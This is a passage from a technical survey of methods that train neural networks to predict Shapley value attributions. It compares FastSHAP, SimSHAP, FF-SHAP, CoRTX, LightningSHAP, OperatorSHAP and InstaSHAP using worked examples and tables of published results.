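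The bias probably arises because gradient descent stops before it reaches the solution. On average, the estimate then lies partway between the starting guess and the exact values. If the starting guess gives each patch an equal share, this bias shrinks the differences between patches but does not change their order. Yet the explainer also ranked the patches less accurately than its labels did, possibly because the remaining differences were too small for the network to learn well.

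The comparison supports the theory but does not isolate the effect of bias, because the three samplers also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would add a known bias to unbiased labels. Moderately biased labels can still be useful. For Banzhaf values, a related kind of attribution, training on labels that the researchers had rescaled in a biased way still modestly improved feature rankings.

### FastSHAP at equal compute

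Stochastic amortization does most of its computation before training, while FastSHAP does it during training. Covert and colleagues therefore compared the two on ImageNette by total computation, including training the explainer. They trained the same ViT-Base architecture with both methods. For stochastic amortization, they used labels from permutation sampling at five sample sizes. They ran FastSHAP with the same number of coalitions and passes as ViT Shapley and measured its error after each pass.

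The two methods had similar errors at every budget, and both were far more accurate than running KernelSHAP separately on each image. FastSHAP was slightly ahead at the largest budget, 3,200 coalitions per image. That budget would be enough for only about 16 random orders of 196 patches, so the labels were rough, but training on them still nearly matched FastSHAP's accuracy.

The small lead is weak evidence that FastSHAP is better, because the researchers did not repeat the training runs to measure random variation. If the lead is real, one possible reason is that FastSHAP keeps drawing new coalitions, while the regression reuses one fixed label per image and may eventually fit the noise in that label. A different sampler might also have changed the result, since all the labels came from permutation sampling.

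With accuracy this close, practical differences matter more. Regression needs no special loss and works with any unbiased sampler. It also doesn't need the surrogate in memory while the explainer trains, a requirement that limited FastSHAP to one input per step with BERT. Developers can reuse stored labels to try several architectures and learning rates, whereas FastSHAP has to evaluate new coalitions in each run. But FastSHAP makes it easier to train on altered images.

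### SimSHAP

Zhang and colleagues developed SimSHAP independently at about the same time. It also trains the explainer by squared error on noisy estimates, but it computes a new estimate at every training step instead of storing one. Each step draws $M$ coalitions $S_1,\dots,S_M$ with the KernelSHAP probabilities and forms the label

$$\tilde\phi_i=\frac{v(D)-v(\varnothing)}{d}+\frac{2H_{d-1}}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}c_i(S_k)\,v(S_k),$$

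$$c_i(S)=1-\frac{|S|}{d}\ \text{ if } i\in S,\qquad c_i(S)=-\frac{|S|}{d}\ \text{ if } i\notin S.$$

$H_{d-1}$ is the harmonic number from the ViT Shapley theorem. The label starts from an equal split of the total. Each sampled coalition then raises the attributions of its members and lowers those of the other features, in proportion to $v(S)$. These changes sum to zero, so every label satisfies efficiency, even one computed from a single coalition.

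In the income example, $d=3$ and $2H_2=3$. Zhang and colleagues use pairing in their experiments, and the example has three possible pairs, all equally likely:

| Coalitions | $v$ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$ | 0.9 and 0.2 | $(0.583,\,0.583,\,-0.467)$ |
| $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ | 0.5 and 0.3 | $(0.433,\,0.133,\,0.133)$ |
| $\{2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ | 0.3 and 0.5 | $(0.333,\,0.033,\,0.333)$ |

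The average is $(0.45,\,0.25,\,0)$, as it should be, but the individual labels are poor. Month of birth has no effect on the prediction, yet its labels range from −0.467 to 0.333. The label variance is 0.183, about four times that of a single random order, which also needs two evaluations of $v$ besides those for the full and empty coalitions.

This estimator is algebraically the same as Covert and Lee's unbiased KernelSHAP from 2020, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a new sampling approach. Only its use as a training target is new. Covert and Lee replaced the sampled matrix $\hat A$ in the KernelSHAP formula with its exact expectation. Because the expectation has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, the formula simplifies to the one above. SimSHAP is therefore also unbiased and has the same higher variance.

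SimSHAP's loss is the plain squared distance between the prediction and the label, whereas FastSHAP's loss measures how well sums of attributions fit $v(S)$. Zhang and colleagues show that FastSHAP's loss is also, up to a constant, a squared distance between attributions, with extra weight on errors in their total. When predictions have the correct total, the extra weight has no effect, and both losses rank explainers in the same order. This may be why the researchers found that the choice of distance made little difference.

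The values in each SimSHAP label sum to the correct total, so the optimal explainer's predictions do too. Unlike FastSHAP, SimSHAP therefore doesn't need a constraint during training or a surrogate run for each new explanation. A trained SimSHAP explainer's predictions will still miss the total slightly, so normalizing them could help.

The losses also differ in their noise. If the features do not interact, the exact Shapley values fit every coalition perfectly, so FastSHAP's gradient at those values is zero for every sampled coalition. SimSHAP's labels still scatter around the exact values, because they depend on $v(S)$ itself. SimSHAP may therefore need larger minibatches or longer training to average out the noise.

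The experiments are consistent with this. With 64 coalitions per input and 1,000 passes through the data, SimSHAP was about as accurate as FastSHAP on the census and bankruptcy data and on a table of news articles with 60 features. On the bankruptcy data, increasing the minibatch from 32 to 1,024 inputs reduced the average L2 error from 0.164 to 0.098, and training for 1,000 passes instead of 100 reduced it from 0.152 to 0.098.

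| Training time in minutes | Census | News | Bankruptcy | CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 11.1 | 16.2 | 2.0 | 97.5 |
| SimSHAP | 7.5 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 324.1 |

SimSHAP trained faster on all three tabular datasets but took more than three times as long on small photographs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slower training to the larger number of masks it needed.

They also warn that an explainer can learn the noise when the dataset is too small. On the Iris data, a table of flower measurements, the average L2 error was 0.577 with five training examples and 0.033 with all 120. Noise may not be the main cause of the larger error, though. SimSHAP draws new labels at every step, so the network cannot memorize them, and five flowers are too few to learn from even with exact labels.

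### Valuing training data

The regression argument applies to any quantity with an unbiased estimator, including the value of a training example. In Data Shapley, the players are training examples, and $v(S)$ is the accuracy of a model trained only on those in $S$. Covert and colleagues estimated each example's value from a few random subsets and trained a network to predict the estimates. With 10,000 examples from a particle physics dataset and 50 subsets per example, the predictions had a correlation above 0.9 with near-exact values, though the benefit was small with only 250 examples. On 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with five subsets each, the correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for the estimates the network was trained on. The predictions also identified mislabeled images better than direct estimates from 100 subsets. Part of that advantage may come from the network's access to the raw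 images, since the estimates came from simple classifiers trained on features extracted by another network.

### How many samples the labels need

Covert and colleagues acknowledge that very noisy labels can make the method ineffective, and that it is hard to know in advance how much computation the labels need for a desired accuracy. The amount depends on the label variance and on how well the network can share information between inputs, and the second factor becomes clear only after training.

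They also leave open whether many noisy labels are better than fewer accurate ones. The simple averaging case gives a partial answer for an unbiased sampler whose variance halves when the number of samples doubles. Labeling twice as many inputs with half as many samples each leaves the error from noise unchanged, and the network trains on more inputs. This favors many noisy labels, as long as more inputs are available. KernelSHAP is less suited to very small samples, because its bias grows and the regression may have no unique solution.

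Developers can increase the number of samples in stages. Because permutation estimates are averages, developers can average results from new random orders into the existing labels, retrain the explainer and check whether the validation loss minus the label variance is still falling. They should keep the validation labels fixed, because more accurate validation labels would lower the loss even if the explainer had not improved.

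## Training on near-exact estimates for tables and text

Stochastic amortization uses little computation on each label and relies on a large training set to average out the noise. The alternative is to label fewer inputs but run the sampling for each one until its label is close to the exact Shapley values. Researchers have tried this mainly on text and tables.

### Networks that copy a slower method

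Before FastSHAP, Schwab and Karlen (2019) had already trained a network to imitate a slow explanation method. Their network, *CXPlain*, predicts leave-one-out effects. For each training input, they remove one feature at a time, run the explained model and record how much its loss on the true label rises. They divide these increases by their sum and train the explainer to match the resulting shares, using the KL divergence. With $d$ features, computing the target shares for one input takes only $d+1$ model calls.

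In the income example, suppose the person earns more than 50,000 dollars, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability. The loss is 0.11 with all features, 1.20 without education and 0.69 without weekly hours, so the shares are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Dividing the Shapley values by their total gives almost the same shares of 0.64, 0.36 and 0. But leave-one-out effects miss features that can replace each other.

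Schwab and Karlen also estimate uncertainty by training several explainers on random resamples of the training data. They use the median of the explainers' outputs as the attribution and the spread as a measure of its uncertainty. On handwritten digits, pixels with a wider spread tended to have larger ranking errors, even with only five explainers.

In *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021) trained language models to copy the scores of any compute-intensive explanation method. Two of their four explainers learned to predict Shapley values estimated by permutation sampling with 20 random orders. One explained a classifier of sentence pairs (the SNLI dataset) and the other a paraphrase detector (PAWS). Each explainer started as a copy of the model it explained, with a new output layer, and was trained with a squared-error loss.

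Nearly all the computation went into producing the labels. On SNLI, producing just under 100,000 labels took more than 600 GPU hours, while training took less than seven. The trained explainer then explained about 10,000 test inputs in two minutes, compared with 48 hours for the sampler, although the explainer processed inputs in batches and the sampler processed them one at a time.

The sampler needed more than 10 orders to match the explainer's accuracy on SNLI, and even 19 were not enough on PAWS. Accuracy here means closeness to a separate 20-order estimate, which has its own sampling errors. Those errors add equally to the measured distances of the explainer and the 19-order run, so on PAWS the explainer must also have been closer to the exact values than the 19-order run. It was therefore about as accurate as its own labels, or better. Schwarzenberg and colleagues treated the 20-order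 estimates as the goal, but their result already suggested that an explainer can average out label noise.

### Text explanations that change with the random seed

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) wanted accurate labels because common sampling budgets gave such unstable results on text. They explained the predictions of two BERT classifiers on 500 texts each, five times with different random seeds. One classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (the MNLI dataset).

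The table shows how well the word rankings from two runs agreed, measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The times are for one text on an A100 GPU.

| Sampler | Yelp agreement | Yelp time | MNLI agreement | MNLI time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 1.9 s | 0.06 | 0.3 s |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.16 | 3.5 s | 0.24 | 2.0 s |
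| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.37 | 33 s | 0.52 | 20 s |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.63 | 123 s | 0.76 | 89 s |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 184 s | 0.75 | 128 s |

With 200 coalitions, a typical number, two explanations of the same Yelp review shared on average only about one of their top five words. Agreement fell as texts got longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can decide a text's label, and that a small sample of coalitions easily misses some of the important ones.

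The numbers 25 and 200 in the table are not comparable, because each order needs one model call per token. For a 100-token review, 25 orders take about 2,500 calls. Yang and colleagues chose permutation sampling with 25 orders for their labels because they found it the most stable. But on MNLI, KernelSHAP with 8,000 coalitions was just as stable and took 30% less time.

Squared error can miss large differences in how two sets of attributions rank words. On Yelp, two KernelSHAP runs with 25 coalitions produced nearly unrelated rankings, but the mean squared difference between their attributions rounds to zero. When all the attributions are small, small differences between runs can change the order of the words.

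### A BERT explainer with one output per token

The explainer of Yang and colleagues is a second BERT model. It turns each token $i$ into a vector $e_i$ that depends on the whole text, and one linear layer converts the vector into an attribution:

$$\phi_i = W e_i + b.$$

The same $W$ and $b$ apply to every token, so the explainer can handle texts of different lengths. It explains only the class that the classifier predicts, and it does not receive that class as an input. Training minimizes the squared error for at most 10 passes through the data. The labels are computed with the classifier itself, not a surrogate, and missing tokens are replaced by a padding symbol. The labels therefore contain no surrogate error, but they rely on inputs that were absent from the classifier's training data.

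The researchers labeled 25,000 Yelp reviews at 184 seconds each, or about 1,280 GPU hours in total. For MNLI they used 9,815 labels from a public collection, which would have taken about 350 hours to compute at the measured speed. They used 80% of each dataset for training. The next table shows rank correlations with 25-order estimates on test texts.

| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |
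| FastSHAP | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Permutation sampling, 2 orders | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Permutation sampling, 3 orders | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Permutation sampling, another 25 orders | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The explainer was more accurate than KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions on Yelp but clearly less accurate on MNLI, where it had less than half as many labels. MNLI may also be harder because a word's effect depends on how it relates to the other sentence in the pair. The FastSHAP result is weak evidence about FastSHAP in general, since memory limits restricted its training to one text per step.

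A perfect explainer would score higher than the last row of the table, which Yang and colleagues describe as an upper bound. That row compares two 25-order runs, which both contain sampling errors. Exact values have no sampling error, and by the usual correction for noisy measurements they would correlate with the reference at about 0.92 on Yelp and 0.87 on MNLI. The gap between the explainer and the best possible score is therefore larger than the table shows.

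The reported mean squared errors are 0.0096 on MNLI and 0.0000045 on Yelp. The Yelp figure cannot be on the same scale as the others. Two 25-order runs have a mean squared difference of 0.0066, so the variance of a single label is half that, 0.0033. No explainer can have an average error below this variance on new texts, yet the reported Yelp error is more than 700 times smaller. The rank correlations are therefore the safer evidence.

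The explainer takes less than 50 milliseconds per explanation. Its headline speedup of up to 60 times is relative to KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions, which is less accurate than the explainer, especially on Yelp. A fairer comparison is with a sampler of equal accuracy. On Yelp, permutation sampling with three orders comes closest in accuracy and should take about 22 seconds, judging by the time for 25 orders. On MNLI, two orders should take about 10 seconds. By this comparison, the explainer is roughly 400 times faster on Yelp and 200 times faster on MNLI, not counting the time to compute labels and train it.

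Most of the accuracy came from the first few thousand labels. The explainer performed well with about 5,000 labeled Yelp reviews, a quarter of the training set. Computing those labels would still take about 255 GPU hours.

Consistency between training runs needed more data. Yang and colleagues trained explainers on five random samples of the training texts and compared their rankings of the same words. With 10% of the data, the average correlation was 0.45 on MNLI and 0.40 on Yelp. It rose to 0.65 and 0.71 with half of the data, and to 0.77 and 0.76 with all of it, when the runs differed only in the random elements of training. Even then, retraining an explainer can change its word rankings about as much as a new seed changes those of a 25-order estimate. On MNLI, the explainers agreed with one another (0.77) much better than with the reference (0.42), so they must share many of their errors,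 and agreement between runs does not prove that they are accurate.

The 2026 dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment* includes this study with the same results. It still covers only BERT, so the approach remains untested on today's much larger language models. Both versions describe a way to improve individual explanations by sampling, which takes a few extra model calls.

### FF-SHAP and the cosine loss

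For tables, Alkhatib and Boström, in *Fast Approximation of Shapley Values with Limited Data*, made three changes to FastSHAP and called the result FF-SHAP:

- The explainer learns from KernelSHAP values that the researchers computed until they converged, instead of from the coalition loss.
- The loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between prediction and label, instead of the squared error.
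- The explainer receives the explained model's prediction along with the features.

They tested it on ten datasets with 5 to 38 features, using it to explain classifiers made of decision trees. The table shows rank correlations with converged KernelSHAP values for six of the datasets, and the average over all ten. The last three columns show results for versions of FF-SHAP.

| Dataset | Training rows | FastSHAP | Squared error | Cosine | Cosine, 15% of rows |
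|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 2,672 | 0.810 | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.803 |
| Electricity | 28,999 | 0.625 | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.655 |
| Higgs | 88,245 | 0.678 | 0.720 | 0.721 | 0.580 |
| Churn | 3,200 | 0.311 | 0.404 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| PC2 | 3,576 | 0.299 | 0.430 | 0.588 | 0.565 |
| MC1 | 6,057 | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.723 | 0.692 |
| Average of ten | | 0.600 | 0.659 | 0.743 | 0.682 |

With all the rows, FF-SHAP had a higher correlation than FastSHAP on every dataset. With 30% of the rows, it was still significantly better overall. With 15%, it was ahead on seven datasets and behind on three, most clearly on Higgs, and the overall difference was no longer significant.

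The cosine loss helps mainly on Churn, PC2 and MC1. On the other seven datasets, the average correlation was 0.741 for FastSHAP, 0.793 for FF-SHAP with squared error and 0.798 for FF-SHAP with the cosine loss, so almost all of the gain there comes from accurate labels and the extra input. The extra input alone raised the average over all ten datasets only slightly, from 0.735 to 0.743.

Some of the gain may come from the choice of reference values rather than from better training. Alkhatib and Boström compute labels and reference values from the explained model, while FastSHAP normally learns from a surrogate. If the two models define different games, FastSHAP scores lower even where it learned its own game well.

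The cosine loss for a prediction $\hat\phi$ and a label $\phi$ is

$$1-\frac{\hat\phi\cdot\phi}{\|\hat\phi\|\,\|\phi\|}=\frac12\left\|\frac{\hat\phi}{\|\hat\phi\|}-\frac{\phi}{\|\phi\|}\right\|^2.$$

The right side is half the squared error after both vectors have been scaled to length one, so every row has equal weight. With the ordinary squared error, rows with large attributions dominate the loss, and training does little to make the explainer rank features correctly where all attributions are tiny. This could explain the result on MC1, if most predictions on MC1 are close to the average prediction.

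Scaling attributions to length one discards their size. In the income example, $(0.45,\,0.25,\,0)$, $(0.90,\,0.50,\,0)$ and $(0.045,\,0.025,\,0)$ all have a loss of zero. A user can therefore tell that education mattered more than weekly hours, but not whether it raised the probability by 45 percentage points or 4.5.

FastSHAP's additive normalization does not fix this. Applied to $(0.90,\,0.50,\,0)$, it subtracts 0.233 from each number and gives $(0.667,\,0.267,\,-0.233)$. The total is now correct, but month of birth, which has no effect, gets a large negative attribution. Multiplying all the numbers by the same factor recovers the exact values here, but it becomes unreliable when positive and negative attributions nearly cancel. If the exact values are $(0.30,\,-0.28,\,0)$ and the explainer outputs $(0.31,\,-0.28,\,0)$, scaling to the correct total of 0.02 makes both nonzero attributions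 about a third too small in magnitude.

Alkhatib and Boström defend the cosine loss with an example in which the exact values are $(0.15,\,0.20,\,0.10)$. The estimate $(0.30,\,0.45,\,0.20)$ ranks the features correctly but is further from the exact values in Euclidean distance than $(0.01,\,-0.01,\,0)$, which ranks them incorrectly. The first estimate is clearly better for choosing the most important features, but it overstates each feature's contribution by a factor of two or more.

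Unbiased noise in the labels also shifts the optimum of the cosine loss, whereas it leaves the optimum of squared error unchanged. In the income example, the two equally likely single-order labels are $(0.30,\,0.40,\,0)$ and $(0.60,\,0.10,\,0)$. The best prediction under the cosine loss points in the direction of the average of the two labels after each is scaled to length one. Scaled back to a total of 0.70, this prediction is $(0.435,\,0.265,\,0)$ instead of the labels' average, $(0.45,\,0.25,\,0)$. Training on more rows would not remove this error, so FF-SHAP needs accurate labels.

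### CoRTX: learning from unlabeled inputs first

Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CoRTX*, reduce the number of labels by first training most of the explainer without any. Their method is a form of contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar inputs similar internal representations. One step works as follows:

1. Take an input $x$ and make many copies, replacing about half of the features in each with a reference value such as the column mean. The researchers made 30 copies for each row of a census table and 300 for each company in the bankruptcy data.
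2. Run the explained model on all the copies and keep the one whose output is closest to $f(x)$.
3. Adjust the network so that its representation $h$ of $x$ is close to the representation $h^+$ of this copy and far from the representations $h_j$ of randomly chosen inputs.

The loss for the third step is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(h\cdot h^+/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(h\cdot h_j/\tau)},$$

where the sum runs over a batch of inputs and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates them. Afterwards, a small network learns to turn representations into attributions from a few accurate labels.

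The method assumes that a copy of an input with nearly the same output also has nearly the same explanation, which is often false. For example, if one feature raises the output by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, hiding both leaves the output unchanged but reduces both attributions to zero. Chuang and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the two explanations, but it includes a term that stays the same however close the outputs are. Their proof also weights all coalitions equally, which gives Banzhaf values rather than Shapley values.

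The experiments are better evidence. On both tables, CoRTX was more accurate than an explainer trained from scratch on the same labels, whatever share of the labels they received. On the census data, choosing the copy in step 2 at random, or choosing the one with the most different output, made the results worse. With 25% of the labels, CoRTX was about as accurate on the census data as permutation sampling with 512 model calls or KernelSHAP with 1,024. A version that learned only the order of the features ranked them even better, but it gave no attributions.

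### Many rough labels or a few accurate ones

With more than 5% of the labels, both CoRTX and the explainer trained from scratch outperformed FastSHAP. Chuang and colleagues conclude that even a few accurate labels help greatly. But labeling 5% of the data still takes many model calls. The census table has 13 features, so an exact label needs all 8,192 coalitions. Labeling 5% of the 26,048 training rows therefore takes about 10.7 million calls, enough to give every row about 410 coalitions. For the bankruptcy data, the researchers sampled 200,000 orders per company. Instead of labeling 5% of the companies this way, they could have labeled all of them with 10,000 orders each, which is still very accurate.

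FF-SHAP's results also suggest that converged labels are a poor use of model calls when unlabeled rows are plentiful. Its labels contain almost no noise, so its remaining errors must come mostly from the network or from having too few rows. On Higgs, training on about 13,000 rows gave a correlation of 0.58, and training on 88,000 gave 0.72. Using rougher labels for more rows might also have raised the correlation, at least with a squared-error loss.

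Covert and colleagues did match the computation, but they compared amortization with sampling each image separately. With a budget of 2,440 KernelSHAP samples per image, separate sampling used all of them for the estimate, while amortization used 2,257 for the label and the rest for training the explainer. Amortization had a lower error for every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with dataset size. This shows that one rough label per image plus training is better than a slightly less rough estimate alone, but not that 10,000 rough labels are better than 1,000 labels with ten times as many samples. Their data valuation results are more relevant to that second comparison. Training helped more with 10,000 examples than with 1,000, which they interpret as a sign that additional noisy labels can substitute for more accurate ones.

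Accurate labels make more sense when inputs are scarce. The Churn table has only 3,200 training rows, so once each row has a label, further model calls can only be used to make the labels more accurate. Cosine and ranking losses also require accurate labels, as does testing the finished explainer. For text, it is still unclear whether to use fewer accurate labels or a larger number of rough ones. The computation that labels 5,000 reviews with 25 orders each could label 62,500 with two orders each, and a two-order estimate already has a correlation of 0.52 with the reference.

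A direct test would build three training sets, each using the same total of, say, 10 million model calls: 1,000 labels of 10,000 calls each, 10,000 labels of 1,000 calls each, and 100,000 labels of 100 calls each. It would then evaluate the explainers trained on each set against the same reference values. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

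## Cheaper explainers, continuous inputs and models that output their own Shapley values

Evaluating $v(S)$ usually takes most of the computation in training an explainer, whether it learns from coalitions or from stored labels. FastSHAP also requires training a surrogate first. Several newer designs reduce this work by changing the network's structure. Some explain an existing model, while others replace it with one that is easier to explain.

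### One network instead of two

LightningSHAP trains a single network that serves as both surrogate and explainer. Napolitano and Cagliero designed it for classifiers that need frequent retraining, because every new version needs a new explainer.

The network outputs a raw number for each feature and class. To value a coalition $S$, LightningSHAP adds up its members' raw numbers for each class and turns the sums into probabilities $p_y(S)$ with a softmax. One run of the network therefore gives the values of any number of coalitions, whereas FastSHAP needs a surrogate run for each. The loss has four terms:

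- the KL divergence between $f(x)$ and $p(S)$, which takes the place of surrogate training
- the squared difference between $p_y(S)-p_y(\varnothing)$ and the sum of the normalized attributions in $S$, which is the FastSHAP loss with $p$ as the value function
- the same squared difference for each feature on its own
- the squared difference between $f_y(x)$ and $p_y(D)$, which enforces efficiency

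This saves time but loses FastSHAP's guarantee. A surrogate learns the conditional expectation because the missing features are withheld from its input. In the published LightningSHAP loss, the raw numbers depend on the complete input, so the proof of that guarantee no longer applies.

The raw numbers also have to fit two scales, probabilities for the attributions and logits for the softmax. Suppose a two-class model's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The correct attributions sum to 0.4 for one class and −0.4 for the other, a difference of 0.8, but the raw sums must differ by 2.2 for the softmax to output 0.9. Normalization removes the excess in equal shares across the features, so even a feature with no effect can end up with a nonzero attribution, and the case for the method therefore rests on experiments.

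The table compares the two methods on six of ten tabular datasets. The error is the average L2 distance from exact or converged values.

| Dataset | Features | Training rows | FastSHAP error | LightningSHAP error | FastSHAP training | LightningSHAP training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 491 | 0.127 | 0.070 | 66 s | 98 s |
| Bank | 4 | 877 | 0.189 | 0.183 | 197 s | 298 s |
| Mozilla | 4 | 9,948 | 0.192 | 0.093 | 1,356 s | 652 s |
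| Credit | 23 | 19,200 | 0.083 | 0.033 | 1,847 s | 720 s |
| Jannis | 55 | 18,458 | 0.178 | 0.145 | 2,572 s | 1,684 s |
| Census | 12 | 20,838 | 0.087 | 0.048 | 1,723 s | 911 s |

LightningSHAP had the lower error on all ten datasets. It took about 50% longer to train on the two smallest, but 35% to 61% less time on the other eight. On two image datasets, it reduced training time by 30% and 54%. Both explainers were much less accurate than permutation sampling, whose error never exceeded 0.012.

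Napolitano and Cagliero also simulated a network intrusion detector that is retrained every day for a week. LightningSHAP's error was 11% to 18% lower than FastSHAP's each day, and its total computing time was up to 70% lower. The last two loss terms seem to matter little on tabular data. Without them, the error on Diabetes was 0.079 instead of 0.070, and it did not change on Bankruptcy or Jannis.

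### Inputs sampled on a grid

A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another, such as the temperature along a metal rod now to the temperature a moment later. The same network can take the input function sampled at 128 points or at 1,024. An ordinary explainer cannot handle both, because each grid point is a feature and the explainer has a fixed number of outputs.

The attributions also depend on the grid. Suppose a model outputs the cube of the total heat in a rod, and the heat is spread evenly and totals 1. If the features are the left quarter and the remaining three quarters, the left quarter adds $0.25^3=0.016$ when it comes first and $1-0.75^3=0.578$ when it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.297. If the rod is instead split into four equal features, each quarter gets 0.25 by symmetry.

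Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley removed this dependence by taking the limit as the features become smaller and more numerous. The resulting Aumann–Shapley value assigns every region of the input a share of the output. For smooth models, this share is the integral of a density over the region.

In a random order of very many tiny features, those that come before a given feature make up nearly the same fraction $t$ of every region, and $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Stiller and colleagues define a game in which holding a fraction $t$ of every region has the same effect as moving the whole input a fraction $t$ of the way from a baseline $\bar u$ to its actual value $u$. If $F$ is the output at one chosen point, the share of a region $B$ is

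$$\Phi(B)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial}{\partial\varepsilon}F\bigl(\bar u+t(u-\bar u)+\varepsilon\,\mathbf 1_B(u-\bar u)\bigr)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}\,dt,$$

where $\mathbf 1_B$ is one inside the region and zero outside. In the heat example, the derivative for the left quarter is $3t^2\times0.25$, and its integral is 0.25. The formula is the same as that of integrated gradients, an older attribution method that averages a model's gradient along the path from the baseline to the input.

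OperatorSHAP uses a neural operator as the explainer and trains it to learn the density. To explain an input with $n$ grid cells, it integrates the density over each cell, which gives $n$ attributions. Training uses the FastSHAP loss on these attributions, with two changes. Normalization divides the efficiency gap among the cells in proportion to their area, and an extra input marks the output point to explain. OperatorSHAP uses no surrogate, because it runs the explained model directly on inputs with the missing cells set to a baseline.

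Training can mix resolutions because the discrete Shapley values approach the integrals of a single density as the grid gets finer. A coarse grid gives only approximate information about that density, but it still moves the explainer in roughly the right direction. The convergence theorem covers a single game on increasingly fine partitions, while the experiments define a slightly different game at each resolution, so how well mixing resolutions works in practice has to be tested.

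Stiller and colleagues tested the explainer on ten physical equations and two fluid flow simulations. They computed most of the reference values using the regression-adjusted sampler of Witter and colleagues, with 300,000 model evaluations per explanation. The table shows the median correlation with these values for four equations and, in brackets, the relative error.

| Equation | 64 points | 256 points | 1,024 points |
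|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (fluid flow in one dimension) | 0.995 (0.10) | 0.985 (0.20) | 0.900 (0.48) |
| Heat in two dimensions | 0.999 (0.03) | 0.993 (0.13) | 0.929 (0.39) |
| Shallow water | 0.996 (0.09) | 0.964 (0.31) | 0.923 (0.53) |
| Reaction–diffusion | 0.980 (0.21) | 0.932 (0.39) | 0.847 (0.63) |

Errors in the reference values probably explain part of the decline on fine grids. The heat equation is linear, so integrated gradients should be almost exact for a model that has learned it well. Yet their relative error also rises from 0.01 at 64 points to 0.39 at 1,024, the same as OperatorSHAP's. Samplers limited to a realistic number of evaluations do much worse on fine grids. With 2,048 evaluations for 1,024 points of the Burgers equation, the regression-adjusted sampler had a correlation of 0.24 and KernelSHAP 0.05. OperatorSHAP's weakest result on a small grid was a correlation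 of 0.74 for airflow around a wing, with 64 regions.

To test transfer, the researchers trained explainers with one resolution left out. On the Burgers equation, this did not change the correlation at either 256 or 1,024 points. On the two-dimensional heat equation, the correlation fell from 0.993 to 0.980 at 256 points, which is between the training resolutions, and from 0.929 to 0.793 at 1,024 points, which is finer than any of them. One component of the explainer tested at 1,024 points was also sized for a coarser grid, which may have contributed to the larger drop. Interpolating between grid sizes therefore seems safer than extrapolating to finer ones.

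Integrated gradients are a strong alternative where the model's gradients are available. They matched or outperformed OperatorSHAP on most of the one-dimensional equations, though they usually took longer. On shallow water with 64 points, their correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.996 for OperatorSHAP, probably because switching off half of the grid points has a different effect from halving the whole input when the model is strongly nonlinear. Integrated gradients also fail when the output is a yes-or-no decision, because the gradient of such an output is zero almost everywhere. OperatorSHAP still had a correlation of 0.99 on such decisions for the Burgers and shallow-water equations with 64 points.

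OperatorSHAP's attributions depend heavily on the baseline. In a model of flow through porous ground, setting the permeability of missing cells to zero blocks the flow, while setting it to the average does not. At 1,024 points, the reference values under these two choices had a median correlation of −0.24.

### Additive models with a few interactions

InstaSHAP uses a model whose Shapley values can be read off directly. A generalized additive model is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few features. With single-feature and pairwise terms, it is

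$$F(x)=f_\varnothing+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Suppose that each term counts only when all of its features are present. A single-feature term then belongs entirely to its feature, and symmetry divides each pairwise term equally:

$$\phi_i(x)=f_i(x_i)+\frac12\sum_{j\ne i}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

A term with three features would contribute a third to each, and so on.

If we leave out month of birth, the terms for the person in the income example are $f_\varnothing=0.2$, $f_1=0.3$ for education, $f_2=0.1$ for weekly hours and $f_{12}=0.3$ for the pair. The Shapley values are $0.3+0.15=0.45$ for education and $0.1+0.15=0.25$ for weekly hours, as before.

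An ordinary additive model cannot be read this way because its terms are not unique. With $f_1=0.6$, $f_2=0.1$ and $f_{12}=0$, the prediction is still 0.9, but the formula gives 0.6 and 0.1. Enouen and Liu solve this by training on masked inputs with the KernelSHAP weights and leaving out every term that involves a missing feature. When only education is visible, the model outputs $f_\varnothing+f_1$, which has to match $v(\{1\})=0.5$, so $f_1$ must be 0.3.

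Pairwise terms can also express redundancy. In the earlier coin example, where two columns record the same flip and the model uses only the first, the conditional game for the input $(1,1)$ has $f_1=f_2=0.5$ and $f_{12}=-0.5$. The negative term cancels the double counting, and each feature gets 0.25. The conditional game needs this pairwise term even though the model has no interactions.

The price is a limit on the interactions that the model can represent. With single-feature terms only, everyone with the same education gets the same attribution for it, whatever their hours. Enouen and Liu measured how much predictive accuracy such limits cost:

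| Task | Unrestricted network | Single-feature terms | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals, normalized squared error | 6.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Tree species, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| 200 bird species in photographs, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

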